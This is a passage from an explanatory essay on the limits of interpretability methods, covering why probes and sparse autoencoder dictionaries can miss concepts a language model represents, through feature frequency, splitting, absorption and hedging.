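When a linear probe fails, the natural next step is to try a nonlinear one. This helped with Othello but not in Hai and Li's experiments. They tested a kernel classifier and a small neural network on 72 combinations of six models, four attributes and different shares of informative texts. The linear probe detected the attribute in 69 combinations, the neural network in 53 and the kernel classifier in 46. The neural network beat the linear probe by more than half a point of AUC in only four combinations, and the kernel classifier in none.

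The two results fit together once one looks at why the linear probes had struggled. In Othello every position contained the colour of every disc, and only the form of the encoding stood in the way. Hai and Li were dealing with texts that mostly contained no signal, and under their assumptions they prove that no classifier of any kind can beat the ceiling that this sets. A flexible probe then only has more ways to fit the noise in 300 examples. Their study says little about concepts that a model encodes nonlinearly, because linear probes found all four attributes almost perfectly when every sentence mentioned them. (They did simulate classes lying on a curved surface, where nonlinear probes didn't help either, but curved encodings in real models are a separate matter that comes up later.)

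A nonlinear probe is worth trying when there are many examples and nearly all of them contain the signal. When there are few examples and only some contain it, a nonlinear probe may fail where a linear one would have succeeded, so reporting that "even a nonlinear probe found nothing" adds very little evidence that the concept is absent.

### What probe accuracy measures

One could go on making the probe more powerful, and in the limit it would almost never fail. Information theory explains why. Write I(A; B) for the information that A carries about B, X for the input text, H for the activations and T for the property that the labels record. A deterministic model computes H from X alone, so

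I(H; T) ≤ I(X; T)

This inequality expresses the earlier point that activations cannot hold information that the input lacked. Garg credits Pimentel and colleagues (2020) with applying it to probing. The two sides are equal if the text can be recovered from the activations, because a decoder could then reconstruct the text and use it to work out the answer and anything else the text determines.

If the activations preserve the text, a failed probe for a property that the text determines never shows that the information is missing. In practice, the activations at one token may lose some of the text, so the equality is only approximate, but the conclusion still holds for most properties that anyone would want to probe. The same reasoning makes a successful probe weaker evidence that the model has a concept. For example, the activations would carry the information about whether a passage has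 an odd number of "e"s, but nobody would credit the model with that concept.

What people want to know is how easily the information can be extracted. Xu and colleagues made this precise in 2020 with a quantity often called usable information. One first chooses a family of probes, such as all linear ones. Let L₀ be the lowest average prediction error that any member of the family can reach without seeing the activations, and L₁ the lowest it can reach with them, both measured by log loss in bits. Then

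usable information = L₀ − L₁

In the simplified Othello case, where m and t behave like two fair coins, knowing both determines a disc's colour, which is one bit of information. The usable information about colour is zero for linear probes, which can do no better than predict 50% every time, and one bit for probes that can multiply m and t. Probing the same activations can therefore fail completely or succeed perfectly, depending on the family of probes.

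Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase as a model processes its input. The list of moves determines the board from the start, but a linear probe can only decode the board accurately after several layers of processing. This makes probing worthwhile, because a high score from a simple probe shows that the model has made a property easier to decode, and a low score suggests that it hasn't, at that layer and for that family. But L₁ is the error of the best probe in the family, and the probe a researcher trains may be worse. With too few training examples, her estimate of the usable information can be zero when the true value is large.

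A powerful probe raises the opposite worry, that it learned the answer from the labels by itself. Millière describes a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They trained the same probe on a control task with random labels, where it could succeed only by memorising. One such task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 93% on the control has a selectivity of only 4 points, so much of its 97% may come from memorisation.

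Control tasks guard against false positives. They do not measure how often a probe misses a concept that is present, and using them can make misses more common, since the usual way to raise selectivity is to choose a simpler probe. Millière reports a continuing debate about this trade-off. Control tasks can also help interpret a null result. If a probe learns the random labels well but fails on the real ones, then the activations carried word identity, the code worked, and there were enough examples to learn something. Wrong labels or a missing signal could still explain the failure.

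### When every probe fails

Yetman gives the best argument for taking failed probes seriously. He agrees that one failure means little, because a small probe may miss information that a more powerful one could extract, just as a child may be unable to follow scavenger hunt clues that an adult could. He therefore recommends using many probes of different kinds. If all of them fail, he holds, that is "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the model carries no information about the property.

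Probes succeed easily, which is a good reason to agree with Yetman. He discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the language model LLaMA to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did well on statements like those in their training set. On negated versions of the same statements, their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases below chance, so they had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training set. Most concepts correlate with many other properties. A probe for "assistant" could succeed by detecting politeness, long answers or the layout of a transcript. If every probe fails, all of these properties must be hard to read from the model, as well as the concept itself. Yetman makes this point when he says that such a failure counts against both the property and whatever correlates with it.

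The Othello case fits Yetman's position better than it may seem to. Linear black-and-white probes failed at all eight layers, but Li and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe, which succeeded, so nobody following Yetman's rule would have inferred that the board was absent. Someone who counted the eight linear failures as separate pieces of evidence would have been misled, because the failures had one cause and together gave little more evidence than a single failure.

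The strength of the evidence from a set of failed probes depends on how the probes differ. Probes that vary only in random seed and layer all share the same labels. A better set would also describe the concept in several ways, read several tokens, and include both a linear probe and a flexible one with enough examples to train it. The texts must make clear whether the property holds, give the model some use for it, and be numerous enough to detect the weakest signal that would matter. If all these conditions are met, a researcher has grounds to put the detection rate of the whole set at 0.9 or more, and the rule from the previous section then greatly lowers her confidence that the concept is present. If every probe shares one doubtful assumption, the detection rate is no higher than the probability that the assumption holds.

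Even a very good set of failed probes is evidence only against information that probes of those kinds can read. The activations probably still determine the answer in some tangled way, so Yetman's conclusion is safer as a claim about usable information than about whether the information is there at all. He also suggests that when all probes fail, the model is probably relying on something like a look-up table. This is harder to accept, because the model might instead use an encoding that nobody has thought to test for. The model's behaviour can help show which is more likely. If a base model handled assistants correctly only in transcripts it had memorised, a look-up table would be a reasonable guess. If it tracked the roles correctly in unfamiliar conversations, with new names and formats, researchers would more likely have probed for the wrong thing.

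## Why can a dictionary have no entry for a concept the model knows?

A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't label any texts, so she avoids the mistake behind the first Othello probes. But she also can't directly choose which concepts the dictionary covers. That depends on what lowers the SAE's training loss, and the model can have and use a concept that would lower this loss very little. Even if the dictionary has a latent for the concept, she still has to recognise it among tens of thousands or millions of others.

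### Why rare concepts lose out

The basic SAE loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the total strength of the active latents. Suppose the model has a feature that is active on a share p of all tokens, always at strength x, in a direction at right angles to everything else. Without a latent for it, the squared error is x² higher on each of those tokens. With a latent at strength z, the feature adds (x − z)² + λz instead, which is smallest when z = x − λ/2. The difference, averaged over all tokens, is what the latent saves:

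saving = p (x − λ/2)²

With λ = 1, a feature that is active on one token in a thousand at strength 2 saves 0.00225, while one that is active on one token in a million at strength 10 saves 0.00009, about 25 times less. To save as much, the rare feature would need a strength of about 48. Under the same formula, a feature weaker than λ/2 saves nothing, however common it is.

The dictionary has a fixed size, so using a latent for one feature means not using it for another, even though the loss doesn't penalize assigning a latent to a feature. Training never explicitly compares features to decide which should get a latent. It adjusts the dictionary a little after each batch of tokens, and a feature that is absent from nearly every batch contributes to very few adjustments, so it can end up without a latent even if the dictionary has spare ones. Many newer SAEs replace the sparsity penalty with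 a limit on how many latents can be active at once, but the error from a missing feature is still proportional to how often the feature is active.

### The missing London boroughs

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that even a very large dictionary can omit concepts the model knows. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of the chat version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked, the model could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. In the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

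That 60% is the detection rate of the whole search. For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt that named it and noted the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activated it, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. For Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would have failed, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just have passed. Some of the missing boroughs may therefore have had a latent that ranked below the top five or whose explanation was too vague.

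Frequency still explains most of the pattern. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAEs' training data. Elements whose names occurred often almost always had a latent, while those whose names were rare did not. The larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts, and the frequency cut-off was roughly the same in all four categories.

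The cut-off depends on the number of live latents, which are latents that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A dictionary had a 50% chance of covering a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The table applies this rule to the three dictionaries.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Live latents | Even chance of a latent at about |
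|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 mention per 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 mention per 12 million tokens |

Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. Size alone is not enough, since the largest dictionary had more than 20 million dead latents, easily enough to give every London borough its own. (A few of these may work, because a latent for something mentioned once in 20 million tokens would often count as dead by this test.) If a concept has to appear some minimum number of times in the training text for an SAE to learn it, as the researchers suggest, then covering rarer concepts takes more text as well as more latents.

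A researcher can use the rule to check her own search by multiplying the concept's frequency in the SAE's training text by the number of live latents. If the product is far below 1, she should expect to find no latent for the concept, whether or not the model has it. For a dictionary with 65,000 latents, a common size among openly released SAEs, the product reaches 1 when the concept is mentioned once per 65,000 tokens, or roughly 50,000 words. Models can discuss many rarer concepts in detail. However, the rule comes from three SAEs on one model and from concepts with one-word names, so it may be quite inaccurate for a concept as diffuse as that of an assistant.

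The same curve supports taking some null results seriously. If the product is far above 1, the detection rate may well be 0.95 or higher, and in the earlier example a null result at that rate lowered a prior of 0.70 to 0.11. If a base model's SAE has latents for hundreds of rarer social roles but none for an assistant, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't treat the assistant as a separate role, at least at that layer.

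Even when a dictionary has no latent for a concept, it may still contain the information. Templeton and colleagues point out that one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City, so the SAE could reconstruct the activation for "New York City" fairly well without a latent for it. A search for single latents cannot find a concept that the dictionary represents only as a combination.

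### Tests in which every feature is known

Nobody has a full list of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so the boroughs and elements are only a sample of what the dictionary might have missed. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the features themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them at a time to make artificial activations. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents to use 20 at a time, so each SAE had the right size and sparsity, which no one can guarantee on a real model.

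The comparison covered four dictionary designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each activation, and BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch. JumpReLU learns a separate activity threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations by itself.

In the more realistic of two settings, the features' frequencies ranged from about 6 in 100 to 3 in a million. All four designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations (an explained variance of 0.71), but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9% of the features. TopK recovered 43%, and like the others, it found mostly the most frequent ones.

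These figures are compatible because the frequencies are so unequal. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. If TopK recovered the most common features, the 57% it missed accounted for just over 1% of activity, so learning them would barely have improved its reconstructions. Its detection rate is therefore 43% for a feature picked at random from the list, but nearly 99% for a feature picked by sampling a random instance of activity. A researcher looking for a particular rare concept has a 43% chance of finding it, or less.

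Frequency can't be the whole explanation. In the other setting, every feature was equally common, yet TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK had a latent close to the true direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features, although its explained variance was still about 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit. The looser limits of the other designs allow dictionaries that reconstruct the activations reasonably well from the wrong directions.

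The test is probably harder than recovering features from real activations in one respect. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, it has one active feature for every five dimensions. When the same researchers trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, they used 80 to 320 latents per token, or one for every 7 to 29 dimensions. If the model has about that many features active at once, they overlap less than the artificial ones. The artificial features were independent of each other, which Korznikov and colleagues list as a limitation. They argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder, and they cite a second benchmark to support this.

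That benchmark comes from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two thirds of the features are arranged in trees, such as "animal", then "dog", then "golden retriever", where a narrower feature can be active only if the broader one is. Others tend to occur together. The benchmark still assumes that every feature is a direction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat it as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails under this assumption is unlikely to succeed on a real model, where the assumption may not hold.

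The researchers scored each latent as a detector for its best-matching true feature, using F1, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best design, Matryoshka, peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. Allowing more latents to be active at once reduced misses but increased false alarms.

The 0.88 is an average over latents, so it doesn't cover features that have no latent. There must be many of these, because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents and could match at most a quarter of the features one to one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made the dictionaries too small, reasoning that real models probably also have more features than any SAE has latents. In a follow-up, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) assumes that SAEs of this size learn roughly the 4,096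 most frequent features and uses the other 12,288 as examples of what they miss. On that assumption, the SAEs detect about 25% of all features and almost none of the rarer three quarters.

The benchmark doesn't settle which dictionary design misses the fewest true directions. Matryoshka matched them best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs, but when Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last and TopK came first by a wide margin. The two groups used different measures and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK. A researcher therefore can't assume that a well-regarded design will give her a high detection rate.

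### Do good benchmark scores show that a dictionary is complete?

Researchers test SAEs before using them. They measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations, how accurately a description of each latent predicts when it is active, how well a single latent picks out a concept, and whether changing latents can edit one fact without disturbing others. An SAE that does well on all four measures might seem unlikely to lack many concepts.

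Korznikov and colleagues tested this reasoning with SAEs that could hardly have learned the model's features. In one version, which they call soft-frozen, each latent starts in a random direction and must stay within about 37 degrees of it. They calculate that, in 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 latents can reach a given direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. The table compares a soft-frozen SAE with an ordinary one. Both use the BatchTopK design and were trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

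| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Picking out a concept with one latent (guessing = 0.50) | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Editing one fact in isolation | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An SAE with no latents along the model's own directions can therefore score nearly as well as a properly trained one. Ordinary SAEs do still learn something. Across 30 comparisons on two models, the ordinary SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on picking out concepts in 21 and on editing facts in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method. That criticism alone weakens a null result, because passing the standard tests doesn't show that an SAE would contain a latent for the concept if the model had it.

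The random baselines also affect the false-find rate. Searching tens of thousands of latents produces some matches by chance, just as scanning many layers does. Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary of fixed random directions could pick out concepts with a single latent about 69% of the time. A researcher who counts 65% as a find will find nearly every concept. A stricter threshold would again make her miss some real finds.

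Their conclusion that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of the simple set-up seems too strong. They based it on the finding that frozen versions of TopK also scored about as well as ordinary ones on real activations, but they had just argued that these scores can't show whether an SAE has recovered the true features. TopK could be recovering many more features than the other designs on real models too, and the scores wouldn't show it.

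Chanin audited several of these measures and found further problems. Two of the measures test the effect of removing the latents most associated with a concept. In some standard versions, their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. When he compared four SAEs that differed in a single setting, he could confidently tell them apart on only seven of 34 scores. The most dependable measure of how well individual latents match concepts used 113 labelled datasets instead of the usual five. A researcher can similarly check how many of a large set of known concepts her dictionary covers, ideally using concepts about as common as the one she is looking for.

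### The SAE's training text and random seed

In the formula for the saving, p is a feature's frequency in the SAE's training text, which can be quite different from the text the model trained on. An SAE can therefore lack a latent for a concept the model knows well if that concept hardly occurs in the SAE's training text. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the two texts because their SAEs' text closely resembled the model's.

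In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) studied the refusal direction, a single direction in a chat model's activations that governs whether it refuses a request. SAEs trained on web text represented this direction poorly, and those trained on chat data represented it better. The frequency argument predicts this result, because refusals are rare on web pages and common in conversations with chatbots.

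Differences in SAE training data can distort a comparison between a base model and a chat model. If a researcher trains the base model's SAE on web text and the chat model's SAE on conversations, an assistant latent may appear only in the chat model's dictionary because only that SAE's training data included enough examples of assistants. The researcher can avoid this problem by running both models on the same mixture of text, including many transcripts in which an assistant speaks. The base model can process these transcripts too, and if it has a feature for assistants, that feature will be active often enough for its SAE to learn it.

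The random seed also matters, as the 30% overlap between Paulo and Belrose's two large SAEs showed. A result from Korznikov and colleagues may help explain the low overlap. After 5% of its training, one of their SAEs already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its latents still pointed almost exactly where they had started. If an SAE can reconstruct most of the variance with directions close to their random starting points, the loss puts only weak pressure on it to learn any particular dictionary. Whether a moderately rare concept gets a latent may then depend partly on the seed.

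### How a searcher can miss a latent that exists

A researcher can also miss a latent even when the dictionary contains it. If there are a hundred thousand latents or more, she needs some way to narrow them down, and each shortcut can discard the one she wants.

The most common shortcut is to search the latents' labels. A language model usually writes these labels by reading the texts on which a latent is most active and describing what they share. If those texts are web pages, a latent that responds to an assistant's replies could get a label such as "customer service" or "answers to frequently asked questions". Searching the labels for "assistant" would then miss it.

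Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case in *Many Are My Names*. They analysed SAEs for the chat model Gemma-3-4B-IT in three settings, in which the model answered as itself, played one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story. They described each latent by how the model's text changed when they added its direction to the activations or subtracted it. Adding one early latent, number 17452, made the model stop telling a story and comment, as an assistant would, on how one might write it. Yet this latent was active only in the story setting, around the start of a story, so a label based on its most active texts would have mentioned stories and not assistants. Three other latents brought out the assistant in this way, and none of the four was active mainly when the model was answering as itself.

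A concept may also show up as the inactivity of some other latent. Danilov and colleagues found no latent that gave a character the assistant's way of speaking and changed nothing else, but they did find latents for the opposite, immersion in a role. One of these, number 133, was active in all of the stories, 45 to 100% of the samples for each persona, and only 4.3% of the samples where the model answered as itself. Subtracting it made characters talk like the assistant. The activations thus distinguish the assistant's manner from a character's, but a search for latents active on the assistant's replies will miss this one. A linear probe avoids this problem because it can give a latent or a direction a negative weight.

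### What the filters removed

Danilov and colleagues also report an absence. They conclude that the personas keep a core of assistant features and that characters in stories lack it. Before reaching this conclusion they filtered the latents heavily:

| Layer | Latents active at the chosen tokens | Latents left after filtering | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11,755 | 108 | 0.9% |
| 17 | 31,357 | 225 | 0.7% |
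| 22 | 26,364 | 196 | 0.7% |

Such filtering is reasonable for finding a few latents worth describing, but it weakens any conclusion that a concept is absent, because it discards more than 99% of the candidates and some of those could represent the concept.

One filter keeps a latent at the boundary between turns only if it is active in at least 40% of samples. The researchers chose 40% because SAEs often split one feature among two or three latents, each active in only some of the samples. If an SAE split a feature evenly among five latents, each would be active in about 20% of samples, and the filter would remove them all.

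The other filter removes latents that are about equally active in all the settings, because they don't help to tell the settings apart. It scores how evenly a latent's activity is spread over six categories (the assistant, the four personas and the stories), where 1 means perfectly even, and removes anything above 0.95. A latent that is equally active for the assistant and all four personas but never active in stories scores about 0.90 and passes. If it is active in stories more than about 17% as often as in each of the other categories, its score exceeds 0.95 and the filter removes it.

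This undermines the claim about stories. Latent 143, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for the assistant and for every persona. It passed the filter only because it was mostly inactive in stories. If the SAE also had latents for assistant traits that stay active while the model writes a story, the filter would have removed them. Danilov and colleagues therefore have good evidence that some assistant latents are inactive in stories. Their stronger conclusion, that the whole core is absent from story characters, requires that no assistant latent stays active.

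Some of their evidence points towards the stronger conclusion. When they added the latents for assistant traits to the activations, nearly all of them changed how the personas behaved and left the story characters unaffected. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by judgement, and they report that the main findings held up on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. But they used the same series of filters on both models, so the second result also leaves out any latents that those filters removed. A direct test would be to add each latent that the evenness filter removed and check whether it makes a character behave like the assistant.

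### Searching for a latent that is known to exist

One way to measure how often a searcher misses latents is to have them look for one that someone else has already found. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with AI agents, language models that can run experiments by themselves. Each of ten agents received a description of a concept, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms, and had to find the best latent for it in a dictionary of 131,072 latents for the chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT. Experts had selected a reference latent for each of the 20 concepts. The agents could write test texts and see which latents were active on them, or measure particular candidates, with no time limit.

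The agents usually found a relevant latent. Tan and colleagues scored how well each submitted latent separated texts about the concept from other texts, including deliberately confusing ones. The reference latents scored 98.9 out of 100, and the agents averaged between 83 and 93. The agents did worse on prominence, averaging between 47 and 75 on a scale where matching the reference latent's rank in the dictionary earns 100. They also had trouble finding latents that could make the model produce the concept. Their best average was 31, compared with 58 for the reference latents.

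Some searches failed even though the agent had the evidence it needed, because it didn't use that evidence properly. In one search for a Portuguese latent, Claude Opus 5 sensibly tested the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then submitted a latent that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Across the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 often had the reference latent in its first list of results but didn't test it.

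The latent GPT-5.6 Sol chose for Portuguese separated the test texts perfectly and was slightly better than the reference latent at making the model write in Portuguese. But it was only weakly active, and on average it ranked about 50 times lower than the reference latent among the latents active on the Portuguese texts. The London borough search, which examined the five most active latents, would have missed a latent like this. If it had been the only Portuguese latent in the dictionary, that search would have recorded Portuguese as missing.

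Each agent had to submit a latent for every concept, so these scores don't measure how often a searcher would wrongly report that a concept has none. The agents also knew that a suitable latent existed and could keep looking until they found a candidate. Someone searching a base model for an assistant concept doesn't know whether one exists, so she has to decide when to stop. If she stops after the first few unpromising candidates, she will record a null result even if the dictionary has a latent for the concept.

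## What happens to a concept when the dictionary's size changes?

A researcher who finds no assistant latent in a dictionary of 16,000 entries will probably try a larger one. This can help because larger dictionaries cover rarer concepts, as in the London boroughs example. But a larger dictionary may also split latents that a smaller one had, so a search for the best single latent can fail because the dictionary is too large or too small.

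### One latent becomes several

Base64 represents any computer file as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that was active on base64 text. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place, which is called feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that one of the three responded to letters in base64, one to digits, and one to stretches that encode ordinary text characters.

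Splitting can lower the SAE's loss. Suppose all base64 activations share a direction, and letters and digits each add a different component. A single latent can reconstruct the shared direction but only an average of the added components. With one latent for letters and another for digits, the SAE can reconstruct both accurately while still activating only one latent per token.

Now suppose that k latents divide a concept equally, and that none of them is ever active on anything else. Each has a precision of 1 (no false alarms) and a recall of 1/k (the share of uses that it catches). The F1 score combines the two:

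F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2/(k + 1)

| Latents dividing the concept | Recall of the best one | F1 of the best one | Its accuracy if half the texts show the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 52.5% |

If a dictionary has 20 latents for the concept of an assistant, perhaps for coding helpers, customer-service bots, ships' computers in science fiction and so on, even the best one will look useless on its own. The researcher will record a null result, although the 20 latents together cover every use of the concept.

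### A general latent with gaps

Chanin and colleagues distinguish splitting from absorption, in which the general latent remains but doesn't activate on some cases it should cover. Their "starts with S" latent was inactive on the word "short" because the latent for "short" supplied the "starts with S" direction instead.

They trace this to the penalty on activity. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The word "short" always starts with S, so its activation is f₁ + f₂. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both on this word, with a total strength of 2. But it can also change the direction of the second latent to f₁ + f₂ and turn the first one off. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the total strength falls to 1. (In an SAE whose directions must have length 1, the second latent needs a strength of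 1.41, which is still an improvement on 2.)

Partial absorption lowers the penalty too. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, p₁₁ the share of tokens with both features, and p₁₀ the share with f₁ alone. The average activity of the two latents is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls steadily as δ rises. Training therefore favours full absorption whenever the narrower feature occurs only together with the broader one.

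Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial activations with four features, one active 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features could appear only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent turned off whenever the rarer feature appeared, so it missed a fifth of its cases. If the common feature varied in strength, its latent sometimes stayed weakly active instead, at 0.22 rather than 1 in one example. Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing activity, because absorption leaves room under that limit for another latent to be active.

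Researchers measured absorption in several hundred SAEs, mostly from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. They looked for words whose first letter a linear probe could identify even though every latent for that letter was inactive. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

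"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE tested, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. The paper describes its measure as an underestimate, because it leaves out words for which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is still weakly active. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has copied the word's first letter to a later token.

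Absorption makes the choice of test passages important. Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for assistants and specific ones for ChatGPT, Siri and Alexa. The general latent might be inactive on any passage that names one of these products, so a researcher whose passages all mention ChatGPT would miss it. Passages about unnamed or invented assistants would be a better test. In a large enough dictionary, the specific latents might cover every case. Then p₁₀ would be zero and a separate general latent would save nothing, so the dictionary would probably not have one.

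### Too few latents for related concepts

Smaller dictionaries have less absorption, but their latents are more likely to mix related features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this mixing "hedging" in *Feature Hedging* and attribute it to the reconstruction error rather than the activity penalty.

Take two features like those above, with f₂ active in a share q of the cases where f₁ is, and give the SAE only one latent. If the latent has direction f₁ + cf₂ and strength 1, the squared error is c² when f₁ is alone and (1 − c)² when both are active. The average is

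(1 − q)c² + q(1 − c)²

which is smallest at c = q. The SAE can therefore lower its error by adding some of f₂ to a latent that should represent only f₁. With q = 0.2, Chanin and colleagues found that the latent's alignment with f₂ was about a quarter of its alignment with f₁. (The calculation gives 0.24 if the latent's strength can vary as well.)

Hedging can occur when two features are correlated, even if neither implies the other. When f₁ and f₂ were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of f₂. When they were positively correlated, it included a positive amount, which a stronger activity penalty could remove. When they were independent, the latent represented f₁ alone.

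To measure hedging on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it, and compared it with a copy that had the same extra training but no new latents. An old latent that had included part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent, and so shift along the new latent's direction. The shifts were much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but they were still above the level expected from chance at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

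Hedging can produce many weak matches for a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, if assistants mostly appear in question-and-answer text, the latent for that format might include a little of the assistant direction and respond slightly more strongly to assistants. Splitting also produces weak matches, but precision can distinguish the two causes. A latent for one piece of a split concept is active on few assistant passages and almost nothing else, whereas a hedged latent is also active on many passages without an assistant.

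### New latents and finer versions of old ones

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out what a larger dictionary adds. They copy a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies something that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had a similar latent, and the stitched SAE now includes the same information twice.

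Testing every combination would take too long, so they instead classed a latent as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). With two GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 entries, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (43%) counted as new. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two SAEs. The other 879 latents resembled ones already in the smaller dictionary.

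The 657 latents seem to reflect the dictionary's larger size rather than a different random start. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, only 6% of the latents counted as new. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 22% higher than elsewhere, compared with 13% for the larger SAE. A researcher looking for "make sure" would have found no latent for it in the smaller dictionary but would have found one in the larger.

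A larger dictionary can also lose a latent that a smaller one had. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents could have one for each colour and each shape, so two are active on a blue square. A dictionary with nine could have one for each combination, so only one is active. This is sparser, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for "blue", and the best single latent is active on blue objects of only one shape, such as blue squares.

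To test whether real latents are combinations of this kind, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so these results don't show that the large dictionary contains only combinations.

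A meta-SAE could help a researcher interpret a split concept. Suppose 20 latents each cover part of what assistants do. If the model has one assistant feature behind them, their directions should share a component, and a meta-SAE might learn a latent for it. If the directions have nothing in common, the model may not represent these cases as one concept, in which case it would be correct to infer that the model has no single assistant feature.

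Results from Leask and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries are more complete but have more composite entries. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They studied only two small models, with dictionaries of up to 98,304 entries, and are unsure whether canonical features exist.

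### Can a curved feature use up the extra latents?

A larger dictionary might also fail to add the missing concept because the extra latents go to a concept that it already covers. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study this possibility for features that form a curve or surface rather than a single direction, such as the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. They treat SAE training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to spend on each feature i, with frequency pᵢ:

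loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

One latent is enough to represent a feature that is a single direction. If a feature's points lie on a circle, however, each additional latent lets the others cover a narrower arc, which lowers the loss a little more. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling. If the feature is common enough, adding another latent for it can reduce the loss more than adding one for a rare concept.

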